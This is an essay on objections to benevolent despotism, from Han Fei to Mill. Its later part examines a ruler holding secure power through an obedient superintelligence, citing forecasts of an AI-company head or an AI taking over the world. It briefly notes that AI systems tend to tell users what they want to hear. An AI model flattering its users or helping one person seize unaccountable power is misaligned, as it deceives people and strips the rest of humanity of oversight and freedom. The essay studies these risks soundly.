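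If a thousand rulers include one sage and one monster, a system that needs a sage fails under 999 of them, while a system that only a monster can wreck fails under one. Han Fei compares this to travel by chariot. With fresh horses every fifty *li* (about 20 kilometres), an ordinary driver can cover a thousand *li* in a day, so nobody has to wait for a legendary one. He applies the same reasoning to a ruler's subjects. In a passage translated in *Han Fei-tzu (d. 233 BCE)*, he says that if arrow makers had to rely on wood that grew perfectly straight, there would be no arrows for a hundred generations.

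Han Fei objected to choosing rulers on merit instead of by inheritance, a remedy that defenders of sage rule might propose. Many of his contemporaries admired the legendary king Yao, who gave up his throne to the worthier Shun. Han Fei hated the story because it encouraged ministers to take their rulers' places. He also doubted that anyone could identify the worthy. In the texts of his school, a man's partisans create most of his reputation for virtue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*. Modern data give some support to this doubt, since Easterly and Pennings could identify few good leaders even after their reigns had ended.

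Pines (2013) argues in *Submerged by Absolute Power* that Han Fei saw the ruler's inadequacy as the main threat to his authority, and wanted to counter it by removing almost every trace of the ruler's personality from government. The ruler would follow fixed standards, hide his preferences and leave daily business to officials. The sinologist A. C. Graham remarked that an elementary computer could do what was left of the job. This solution has a serious weakness, because a ruler with the power to enforce the rules can also ignore them, and a mediocre ruler may not see why he shouldn't. Han Fei's argument leads more naturally to legal limits on the ruler, which he never proposed.

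### One judge or many

Plato's pupil Aristotle asked in the third book of his *Politics* whether it is better for the best man to rule or the best laws. He was answering the claim that an expert decides better when nothing can overrule him:

1. Every human being has passions, and anger or affection can distort the judgement of even the best person.
2. Law has no passions.
3. Where the law cannot settle a case, many people together usually judge better than one and are harder to corrupt, as a large body of water is harder to pollute than a small one.
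4. So law should rule, and a body of citizens should decide what it leaves open.

Aristotle also answers the comparison of rulers with physicians. A doctor has no reason to harm his patients and earns his fee by curing them, whereas people in office often act out of spite or favouritism. Patients who suspected that their enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated from a book. Aristotle adds that doctors call in other doctors when they fall ill.

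The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a crowd can judge better than an expert. If 25 people vote on a question with two answers, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice means each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 will be right only about 15 per cent of the time.

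A sensible despot could get the same benefit by consulting widely, and Aristotle notes that monarchs already use their friends as extra eyes and ears. But advisers who depend on him are unlikely to judge independently, and frightened ones will agree with him. Hobbes objected to the other half of the argument, writing that laws are only "words and paper" without people to enforce them, so people rule in every state. That is true, but it matters whether the person who enforces a law can also change it to suit himself.

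Aristotle conceded that if one man surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability, the others should obey him as their king. His objection therefore applies to the despots a country is likely to get, not to a perfect one.

### What a good reign leaves behind

Locke thought that a good king could endanger his people's freedom after his death. In his *Second Treatise* (1689) he accepts that a ruler sometimes has to act without the law's permission, or even against it. An official may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, for example. The danger comes from what people then get used to:

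1. A good ruler goes beyond the law for the public's benefit, and his subjects reasonably let him.
2. They get used to a power that has no fixed limits.
3. A worse successor claims the same power as his right and uses it against them.
4. A very good reign can therefore do more than a mediocre one to prepare the way for tyranny.

Locke cites a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The French philosopher Denis Diderot said much the same to an autocrat, Catherine II of Russia, when he visited St Petersburg in 1773 and 1774. He told her that all arbitrary government was bad, even under a good, firm, just and enlightened master. He warned that two or three such reigns in a row would be one of the worst things that could happen to a nation, because its people would be so happy that they would forget their rights.

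Catherine later recalled telling Diderot that he worked on paper, which puts up with anything, whereas she had to work on human skin. This was a fair complaint about impractical advice, but it did not answer his warning. A better reply is that rulers can also leave precedents for restraint, as Chiang Ching-kuo did when he let an opposition party form. That reply weakens the warning only for despots who use their last years to limit their own office.

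A successor may also simply undo the good ruler's work. Catherine's son Paul began to reverse her policies as soon as he succeeded her. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher, is the more famous example, because he came closer than almost any other ruler to Plato's ideal. He died in 180, leaving the empire to his son Commodus, who had senators killed, fought as a gladiator and was murdered in 192. Five men claimed the throne in the following year. The argument from succession is short:

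1. A despot's achievements rest on his own will, because no law binds the next ruler to continue them.
2. No known method of choosing successors picks a good one every time.
3. A bad successor inherits all the power, and it takes less time to wreck a government than to build one.

Even a method that picked a good ruler 80 per cent of the time would have only about an 11 per cent chance of picking ten in a row.

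Marcus and the three emperors before him each came to power through adoption by an emperor who had no living son. Adoption seemed a better way to choose rulers than birth, and Edward Gibbon thought that people had never been happier than in the 84 years that ended with Marcus's death. But Marcus had a son, Commodus, and passing him over would have left the chosen heir with a dangerous rival. Gibbon also remarked that this happiness was unstable because it depended on the character of one man.

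Plato blamed the failures of royal heirs on their upbringing rather than bad luck, and thought the sons of very rich monarchs never turned out well. That is too pessimistic, because in modern data hereditary rulers with few constraints were associated with faster growth than other rulers. But even if hereditary rulers do well on average, an individual heir can still be as bad as Commodus.

### Kant on being treated as a child

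The remaining objections apply even to a despot who is wise, incorruptible and immortal. They deny that subjects lose nothing important by having no say. Immanuel Kant, in an essay of 1793 on theory and practice, considered a ruler who is as benevolent to his people as a father is to his children, and called this the greatest despotism imaginable:

1. Adults are entitled to seek happiness in their own way, provided they leave others the same freedom.
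2. A paternal ruler decides for them what their happiness consists of, and they have to rely on his kindness to get it.
3. He thereby treats adults as children who cannot tell what is good for them.
4. This wrongs them even if he is kind and his decisions are correct.

Kant's argument is stronger against paternalism than against autocracy. A despot could keep order and let his subjects live as they liked, while an elected parliament could ban gambling for everybody's good. Kant partly accepted this. He praised Frederick the Great of Prussia for letting people think for themselves about religion, and later wrote that a monarch could govern in a republican spirit. Most of Kant's objection would not apply to such a ruler, although his subjects would still depend on his choosing to rule this way.

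### The kind master

Republicans object to exactly that dependence. In this context, republicans are thinkers who follow the Roman idea that a free person is one who has no master. The Roman statesman Cicero wrote that freedom means having no master, rather than having a just one. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). He says that one person dominates another if he is able to interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions:

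1. People are unfree if someone dominates them, whether or not he ever interferes.
2. A despot can interfere with any of his subjects as he pleases.
3. His kindness makes him less likely to use this power, but he still has it.
4. So the subjects of even the kindest despot are unfree.

In later work Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but the law and customs of the time let him forbid whatever he likes, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look each other in the eye without fear or deference, which neither Nora nor a courtier can do.

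Pettit rejects the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin, who held a version of it, accepted that a liberal-minded despot might allow his subjects more personal freedom than a democracy does. Matthew Kramer defends the view with the example of a gentle giant who could enslave a whole village but has no wish to go near it. It seems odd to say that the villagers are already unfree. If the giant's power worries us, that may be because powerful people are unpredictable in real life, in which case our worry is about the probability of interference.

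Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). In a democracy, enough citizens could also band together to oppress someone. If the mere ability to oppress makes people unfree, nobody can be free under any government. Pettit can answer that citizens who would have to organise first are less of a threat than a ruler who only has to give an order. That seems right, but it makes domination a matter of degree.

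The gentle giant is a strong counterexample to the claim that domination always destroys freedom, but it doesn't show everything that is wrong with despotism. The giant leaves the villagers alone, whereas a despot's subjects have to obey his decisions on taxes, schools and war, and can't make him listen even when he is wrong.

### Mill on a passive people

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), makes a claim about what happens to people under such a ruler. He first points out how much the phrase "a good despot" conceals. The despot would have to know in detail what was happening in every department and district, and he would have only 24 hours in a day. Mill then grants all this for the sake of argument and asks what sort of people would live under "one man of superhuman mental activity":

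1. Subjects with no say in public affairs have little reason to think about them, because few people think hard about things they cannot influence.
2. They also stop caring about their country if there is nothing they can do for it.
3. Their minds and sympathies shrink to private life, and the nation declines.
4. The most important task of a government is to improve the people themselves.
5. So a good despotism fails at its main task, however well it manages everything else.

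Mill concludes that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. He argues that Augustus's mild rule left the Romans too submissive to resist his cruel successor, Tiberius.

Mill also considers a despot who tries to avoid the problem by allowing a free press and elected councils. Public opinion will sooner or later turn against some policy. If the despot gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he has to crush the opposition or live with a conflict he will eventually lose. In the meantime his people would be "legally slaves", since he could take back their freedoms whenever he liked. The chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, ends by arguing that everyone should ultimately have a share in sovereign power.

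One strong reply to Mill is that democracy gives most people very little to do. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that ordinary citizens reason worse about politics than about their own affairs, because their vote has almost no effect on the result. Mill partly anticipated this, since he valued service on juries and in local offices more than the occasional vote, and thought that even the smallest public task was useful. But then his argument supports local participation, which a despot could also permit.

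The historical evidence for Mill's theory is mixed. He predicted that a despot who really educated his people would teach them to demand control of their own lives, and South Korea in 1987 is a good example. But a quarter of a century of autocracy had not made Koreans passive. Mill could reply that their rulers were too harsh to have that effect. Oman under Qaboos is closer to the mild despotism he had in mind, yet Omanis also protested in 2011 to demand jobs and an end to corruption. People probably lose some practice in self-government under a despot, but it is doubtful that they lose the capacity for it.

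### Akbar, Charlemagne and "barbarians"

Mill made large exceptions to his argument. He accepted a temporary dictatorship in an emergency if the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to freedom, as Mill thought Solon had done in Athens. In *On Liberty* (1859) he went much further, calling despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Until people could improve through free discussion, he wrote, they could only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one.

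Mill's two best examples of good despots are Akbar and Charlemagne. Akbar, who ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605, abolished a tax on non-Muslims and employed Hindus in high office. Charlemagne promoted learning and law across western Europe. But Akbar's army massacred the people of Chittor in 1568, and Frankish annals report that Charlemagne had 4,500 Saxon prisoners killed in one day in 782. Both examples are also vulnerable to the argument from succession, since Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb brought back the tax and Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire.

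Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and his exception covered its rule in India. Modern critics such as Uday Singh Mehta and Jennifer Pitts object that he sorted whole societies into civilised and barbarous with little attention to how they worked. The exception also fits badly with his own theory. If people learn to govern themselves by taking part in government, despotism is a poor way to prepare them for it, and if despotism causes stagnation, as Mill says it does in Asia, then stagnation is a poor reason for more despotism. The foreign ruler also has a conflict of interest, because he decides when his subjects are ready for freedom and loses his power if he decides that they are.

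James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who had also served in the government of India, attacked Mill's exception from the opposite side in 1873. If Akbar could coerce people for their own good, he asked, why couldn't educated Englishmen coerce ignorant ones? Stephen wanted more coercion at home, but his question has force even if one rejects that conclusion. Mill never drew the clear line he needed between peoples who can improve through discussion and peoples who can't.

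### Which objections evidence could answer

Most of these objections are predictions, so evidence could in principle weaken or refute them.

| Objection | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Good despots are too rare | A way of choosing rulers that reliably finds good ones in advance |
| Unaccountable power corrupts | Many rulers who kept the same aims through decades of unchecked power |
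| One person judges worse than law or many people | Better decisions by unchecked rulers than by councils and courts in similar cases |
| Good reigns set dangerous precedents | Successors who usually accept limits after a good reign |
| Successors undo the work | Good government that lasts through several changes of despot |
| Subjects become passive | Informed and active citizens after generations of mild despotism |
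| Paternal rule treats adults as children | None about income, health or safety |
| A kind master is still a master | None about income, health or safety |

Mill's objection that despotism makes its subjects passive applies even to a perfect ruler, but it is a factual claim that historical evidence could refute. Proof that a despot's subjects were rich and healthy would not refute Kant or Pettit, because neither denied that this was possible.

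People who accept Kant's or Pettit's argument may still disagree about how much weight it should have. A mother whose child would die under an incompetent elected government might reasonably prefer Qaboos. If political freedom is part of welfare, every despot who withholds it makes people worse off in that respect, though some may make up for it by saving lives. Someone who thinks no one may rule adults without their consent will reject this kind of weighing altogether.

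The two kinds of objection also differ on how much a ruler's values matter. Han Fei, Locke and Gibbon think they matter so much that no country should rely on its ruler having good ones. Pettit thinks subjects have a master whatever the ruler's values are, although those values greatly affect how the master treats them.

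## One ruler with an obedient superintelligence

Every ruler discussed so far needed other people. Leopold needed men to collect rubber, Qaboos needed soldiers and teachers, and Plato's philosopher-kings would have needed farmers. Advanced AI might end this dependence. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Suppose also that it reliably does what one person wants and controls enough machines to grow food, run factories and fight. That person would have secure power, meaning power that does not depend on subjects and that no rival or revolt can threaten.

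Nobody knows whether engineers can build a superintelligence or make it obedient. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, guesses in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* that the head of an AI company has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of becoming dictator of the world in this way, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. The estimate leaves out small groups and heads of state, who might do the same.

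### Labour, soldiers and consent

People who cooperate with a ruler can stop cooperating. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research questions on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of soldiers who refuse orders and officials who work slowly on purpose. Frederick the Great's civil servants protected serfdom from him in much the same way. AI agents could be far more loyal. If they were, Weber's claim that all rule rests on some consent, at least from a staff, would be false, and the ruler would need no winning coalition.

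Olson's encompassing interest would disappear too. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that governments build schools and maintain courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI does the work, government revenue comes from whoever owns the AI, and schools no longer add to it. Drago and Laine compare this with states that live on oil, but they expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because oil runs out and still requires some workers, whereas AI keeps improving and could also replace soldiers and officials.

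Rulers of oil states have treated their subjects very differently, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who attribute the generosity of Oman and other Gulf monarchies to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this threat would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect rebels early and defeat them with drones. Norway shared its oil money widely because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, but this ruler's subjects would have no democracy to protect them.

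The argument is convincing about incentives, but Drago and Laine also assume that powerful people don't care about anyone else for their own sake. In the simple model, this means that *a*, the weight a ruler gives to subjects' welfare, is zero. If *a* is above zero, a ruler may pay for schools that earn him nothing. A ruler's values mattered most in that model when he had little need of his subjects, and a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no need of them.

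A ruler who no longer needs workers also has one less reason to be cruel. Leopold's sentries whipped men who brought in too little rubber, and a ruler with enough machines would have no use for forced labour. But people he doesn't need can still be in his way, for example by living on land he wants.

### Rivals

Fear explains much of the violence in the historical cases. Mugabe met electoral defeats with force partly because a new government might have put him on trial. A ruler whom nobody could remove would lose this motive. But fear also led some rulers to help their subjects. Park built up industry because he feared North Korea, and Qaboos opened clinics in Dhofar while he was fighting rebels there. A ruler with secure power would also have less reason to develop his country.

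The ruler might also stay afraid when he had no reason to be, since secure power can calm him only if he believes his power is secure. Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals before 1937, yet he became more convinced that enemies surrounded him.

Rivalry would continue if several rulers each controlled a superintelligence. Anything they spent on the people they ruled would leave less for weapons, so the rulers who cared least about their subjects might win. Some people therefore think one dominant power would be safer than several equal ones, and they point to the small number of wars between states in the decades of American dominance after 1990. But the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Congo also happened in those decades.

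### Information and ability

Bad information should be one of the easier problems for a superintelligence to solve. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a province near Moscow, promised Khrushchev to triple the province's meat deliveries in a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other provinces. Production collapsed in 1960, and he killed himself. A system that could inspect every farm and had no career to protect would have exposed the plan at once. With such a system, ignorance would explain much less of a ruler's bad conduct than it has in the past.

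However, a truthful adviser helps only if the ruler is willing to listen. Some rulers, including Mao and Mugabe, heard the truth and turned on the people who told them. Today's AI systems already tend to tell users what they want to hear, and a ruler could order a better system to do the same.

Differences in ability, which had large effects among European monarchs, would matter much less. A superintelligence would give every ruler almost the same ability, much as a calculator lets a poor mathematician multiply as well as an excellent one. The growth studies could not separate the effects of rulers' goodwill from those of their ability. If rulers no longer differed in ability or information, most of the remaining variation would come from their values and any beliefs they refused to correct.

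A leader's total effect would also be larger. Weak governments may have limited what leaders could do in the poorest countries, but a superintelligence could carry out its ruler's wishes, kind or cruel, far more fully than any government in history.

### Death, succession and lock-in

Many of Stalin's and Mao's subjects were better off after their rulers died. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, ask readers to imagine that Hitler or Stalin had an obedient AI and could live forever by copying his mind into a computer. His subjects would then never get relief from his dying of old age.

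Permanent rule would also remove the problem of bad successors. If Marcus Aurelius had lived for ever, Commodus would never have succeeded him. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would also have less reason to neglect the distant future than an old dictator or one without an heir. These are advantages if the ruler is good.

A permanent ruler is a much bigger gamble than a series of rulers. Suppose that the quality of rulers has a standard deviation of 1 and that each ruler is an independent draw. The average quality of ten successive rulers has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, because the good and bad ones partly cancel out. With one permanent ruler, it stays at 1. Real successors often resemble each other, so the true difference is smaller. But people today can also sometimes flee from a bad ruler to a better one in another of the world's nearly 200 countries, which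 would be impossible if one person ruled the whole world.

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that technology could make one set of values permanent, which he calls lock-in. In remarks from 2020 that Althaus and Baumann quote, he said that even if AI doesn't take over the world, "it still could be some individual". He has since argued that such a takeover would probably be bad even if the individual were fairly decent. People have improved their moral views partly by having to defend them in public, as slave owners eventually had to do against abolitionists, but a dictator can ignore his critics.

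MacAskill also thinks that a world with one ruler would lose the benefits of trade between people with different values. Suppose one person cares mostly about ending animal suffering and another mostly about exploring space. If they share power, each can give way on what matters less to them, and both can get most of what they want. If the second person rules alone, he has no reason to do anything for animals.

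A critic replied that persuasive AI systems might ruin public debate even without a dictator, which is a serious worry about any future with advanced AI. The critic also argued that a wise ruler could find new ways to test his own moral views, but this is less reassuring because it depends on the ruler already being wise.

### Sharing a much larger economy

Even a ruler with very little goodwill might make his subjects rich, as an invented example shows. The ruler divides the world's output between himself and everyone else, and wants to make this sum as large as possible:

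ln(own share) + *a* × ln(subjects' share)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time a share doubles, so a tenth palace adds less to the ruler's satisfaction than the first did. Let *s* be the subjects' share. Giving them slightly more is worth *a*/*s* to the ruler and costs him 1/(1 − *s*). The best share for him is the one at which these are equal:

*s* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

If *a* is 0.01, the subjects get about 1 per cent of output. If AI has made the economy a thousand times larger, that is about ten times today's output. The world now produces roughly $14,000 per person a year at market exchange rates, so the subjects would have an average of about $140,000 a year if their numbers stayed the same.

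The table shows what the subjects would receive in total, as a multiple of today's world output.

| Weight on subjects' welfare (*a*) | No growth | Economy 100 times larger | Economy 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

This result depends mostly on economic growth. In today's economy, a ruler with a weight of 0.01 would leave his subjects about $140 each, and most of them would starve.

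The result also depends on the ruler's wants levelling off. The ruler with gas wells in the earlier example valued each unit he kept as much as the one before, and he spent 100*a*² on clinics. With *a* at 0.01, he would spend 0.01 units whether he had 100 or 100,000, because extra money doesn't change what a clinic is worth to him compared with a unit for himself. People get tired of palaces, but a ruler who wants to settle as many planets as possible or build ever larger monuments could use any amount of wealth.

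If *a* is zero, the subjects get nothing, however large the economy is. If *a* is negative, the ruler gains from every cut in their share, and he may also spend his own share on hurting them. A ruler can feel both charity and a wish to dominate, so he might treat some groups generously and others cruelly. He might also spend the subjects' share on a few favourites, as many rulers have favoured their home regions.

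Finally, the example measures only income. A subject with $140,000 a year might have good health care and still be unable to criticise the ruler. Growth can't solve this, because a ruler who lets his subjects remove him has given up secure power. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Under secure one-man rule, they would have less political freedom to lose than the other two billion or so, but they would lose any hope of gaining it. Kant and Pettit would object to a ruler whose subjects can't remove him, however much he gave away.

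### Would secure power improve a ruler?

In 2026, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it debated on LessWrong how a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would behave. Both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence yet, or that it followed good moral values instead of one person's orders. But they expected very different results if one person did control it.

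Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, gives the more hopeful view. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm.
2. Most of the harm that past rulers did came from fear, greed or ignorance, and little of it from sadism.
3. A ruler with secure power and an honest superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could have almost anything he wanted and could learn the truth by asking.
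4. Making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing.
5. People become better in safe circumstances, and he would have centuries in which to reflect.
6. The outcome will therefore probably be good, even if he isn't especially good when he takes power.

Herd puts the probability of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, though he stresses how uncertain he is. He also argues that giving powerful AI to everyone would be more dangerous because somebody would use it to build terrible weapons, but even if he is right, one ruler could still be dangerous.

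The first premise is plausible, but we can infer little from it about how much goodwill people have. One reader dismissed Herd's essay as a claim that "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and argued that someone who would torture people for a small profit is evil even if he takes no pleasure in their pain. Herd answered that such a ruler would no longer have any profit to make from it. Both have a point. A person who hurts others for a small gain must give their welfare very little weight, but even that may be enough for him to treat them well if his own wants level off and the economy becomes enormous.

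Both writers cite Leopold II on the second premise. Cousin_it notes that he was good to Belgians and terrible to the Congolese, and concludes that people with power mistreat those who have none. Herd blames the profits from rubber. The case can't show which explanation is right, because the Congolese were both powerless and profitable to exploit. A commenter on *What is malevolence* argues that Leopold's own character must also have mattered, because other colonial regimes were less brutal. But France copied his system in the neighbouring French Congo.

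Cousin_it's stronger example is the treatment of Native Americans. The early United States hardly needed their labour, yet it drove them from their homes. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would have plenty of resources without taking anyone else's. The second claim is true only if the ruler's wants are limited.

Cousin_it disputes the third premise, arguing that rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. His example is the American government's demand that the AI company Anthropic lift its limits on the government's use of its AI. A ruler might insist on a system that never questioned him, and then lose touch with reality. Herd thinks a system that can plan so well would not flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. But he admits that people often avoid those who raise painful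 questions.

Another commenter pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A ruler who craved admiration might reshape his subjects' culture to get it. Herd accepted that this was a real concern but thought the simplest way to win people's approval was to give them good lives. However, autocrats have often silenced their critics and controlled the press instead.

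The fourth premise holds almost by definition for a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, since he would give up very little by helping people. But he might not help them in ways they want. Cousin_it suggests that he might prefer to create new creatures that please him more than humans do. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose his religion or try to change people's sexuality, and he could do so as easily as he could help.

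Equatorial Guinea is the closest thing to a historical test of whether a ruler will provide for his people when he can easily afford to. President Obiang neglected basic health care, though he could have paid for it and still had plenty of oil money left to guard against coups.

### Reflection over centuries

Herd's fifth premise, that secure power improves people, has the least evidence. Experiments that gave people power for a few minutes found that some became more selfish, but nobody has tested the effect of perfect safety over centuries. Herd bases the premise on a general view of human nature, that circumstances shape character more than people usually think and that competition brings out the worst in us.

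One commenter thought comfort would more often make a ruler complacent. People usually re-examine their lives when something has gone wrong, and a ruler whose every wish came true might never feel the need. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, matures only if he asks to, and so is unlikely to become a good adult.

Herd could answer that centuries provide many chances to start reflecting. But they also provide many chances to do something irreversible first, such as ordering the AI to hide all criticism or to alter the ruler's own mind. Suppose that each year he has a small probability *p* of beginning serious reflection and a small probability *q* of making such a mistake. The probability that reflection comes first is about

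*p*/(*p* + *q*)

If both are 1 per cent, reflection comes first about half the time. If *q* is three times as large as *p*, it comes first about a quarter of the time. A long life makes it almost certain that one of the two will happen, but doesn't affect which is likely to come first.

Reflection might not lead where Herd expects either. He thinks most people would eventually want to give others both freedom and happiness, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. In reply, the commenter compared this to a Christian who can't imagine anyone going forever without trying to worship God. A ruler might just as easily settle on Confucianism or a doctrine the AI had invented for him.

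Herd replied that he didn't need anyone's values to change, since the average person's existing values would produce good results. This simplifies the argument but removes its fifth premise. The case for optimism then rests mostly on the claims that nearly everyone has some goodwill and that generosity would require giving up almost nothing.

Cousin_it argues that people usually do better when they hold power themselves, and notes that famines killed millions in India under British rule and ended with independence. The history is broadly right, although droughts in the 1960s and 1970s still caused some deaths from hunger. But it is evidence that rulers behave better when voters can punish them, which doesn't show how a ruler would behave if he had nothing to gain from his subjects' hunger and could end it with a single order.

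### Who would seek such power

Even if most people would rule well, the person who ends up with secure power may not be typical. Althaus and Baumann define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating others for one's own ends). They cite evidence that such people may be unusually common among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. They also cite research suggesting that these traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, which is a problem for Herd's view that a ruler would improve once safe.

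Herd guesses that less than 1 per cent of people wish others more harm than good. If the true figure is 1 per cent and such people are ten times as likely as others to gain this kind of power, the probability that the ruler is one of them is

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9 per cent

This is near the top of Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent for a terrible outcome. If they are fifty times as likely to gain it, the probability is about a third. Nobody has measured how strong this selection is, so Herd's estimate could easily be too low. It could also be too high, because taking control of an AI might require more technical foresight and less political ruthlessness than becoming a dictator has.

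Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, also expects selection to favour self-obsessed and callous people, and warns that humans sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. In Herd's favour, he argues that such people often behave badly because it helps them to get ahead, and that someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less reason to. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI systems in control would do less harm than a human dictator. He calls his note rough, and in its LessWrong discussion a commenter recalled having considered the question before with others and reached the opposite conclusion.

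The historical evidence on malevolent leaders is weaker than it seems. Althaus and Baumann name Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, but they accept that historians may notice cruelty more readily in rulers who caused great harm. Woods's grades for kings had the same problem. Althaus and Baumann's evidence that Mao enjoyed torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China distrust. Mao's conduct during the famine looks more like indifference than sadism.

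Fanatics may be as dangerous as sadists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A fanatic can believe that he loves humanity and still think it right to make unbelievers suffer. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that more thought would not necessarily remove malevolence or fanaticism. A fanatic is already certain, so he may use centuries of reflection to refine his doctrine. A commenter on the fanaticism essay suggests that a ruler who simply wanted to conquer would be less dangerous, because he would not want to cause suffering for its own sake and might compromise.

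Screening out such people would be difficult. Questionnaires are easy to cheat on, and the most dangerous people have enough self-control to seem kind for years. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop character tests that nobody can fake. Without such tests, the choice of a permanent ruler would depend on reputation, which Han Fei thought a man's partisans could manufacture.

### The nearest historical cases

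Four rulers in the earlier cases came fairly close to not needing their subjects: Leopold in the Congo, Niyazov in Turkmenistan, Obiang after the discovery of oil and Qaboos after the Dhofar war. Only Qaboos clearly used his wealth to improve most people's health and schooling, and none of the four gave his subjects much political freedom.

If each such ruler had a 90 per cent chance of governing well in income and health, the probability that no more than one of four would do so would be about 0.4 per cent. This calculation is unfair to Herd in two ways. These four are not a random sample, since writers pay more attention to extreme cases, and none of them had secure power. Leopold had debts and faced growing criticism abroad, Obiang feared coups, and all four expected to die.

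So Herd has to argue that complete security would change a ruler's conduct much more than near-security did. This is possible because a ruler who fears even one coup may still spend most of his money on guards. But Herd's estimate of 90 to 99 per cent depends on a change that nobody has observed. Cousin_it's expectation that such a ruler would mistreat his subjects also goes beyond the evidence, because Qaboos kept building schools after the collapse of the rebellion that first gave him a reason to build them.
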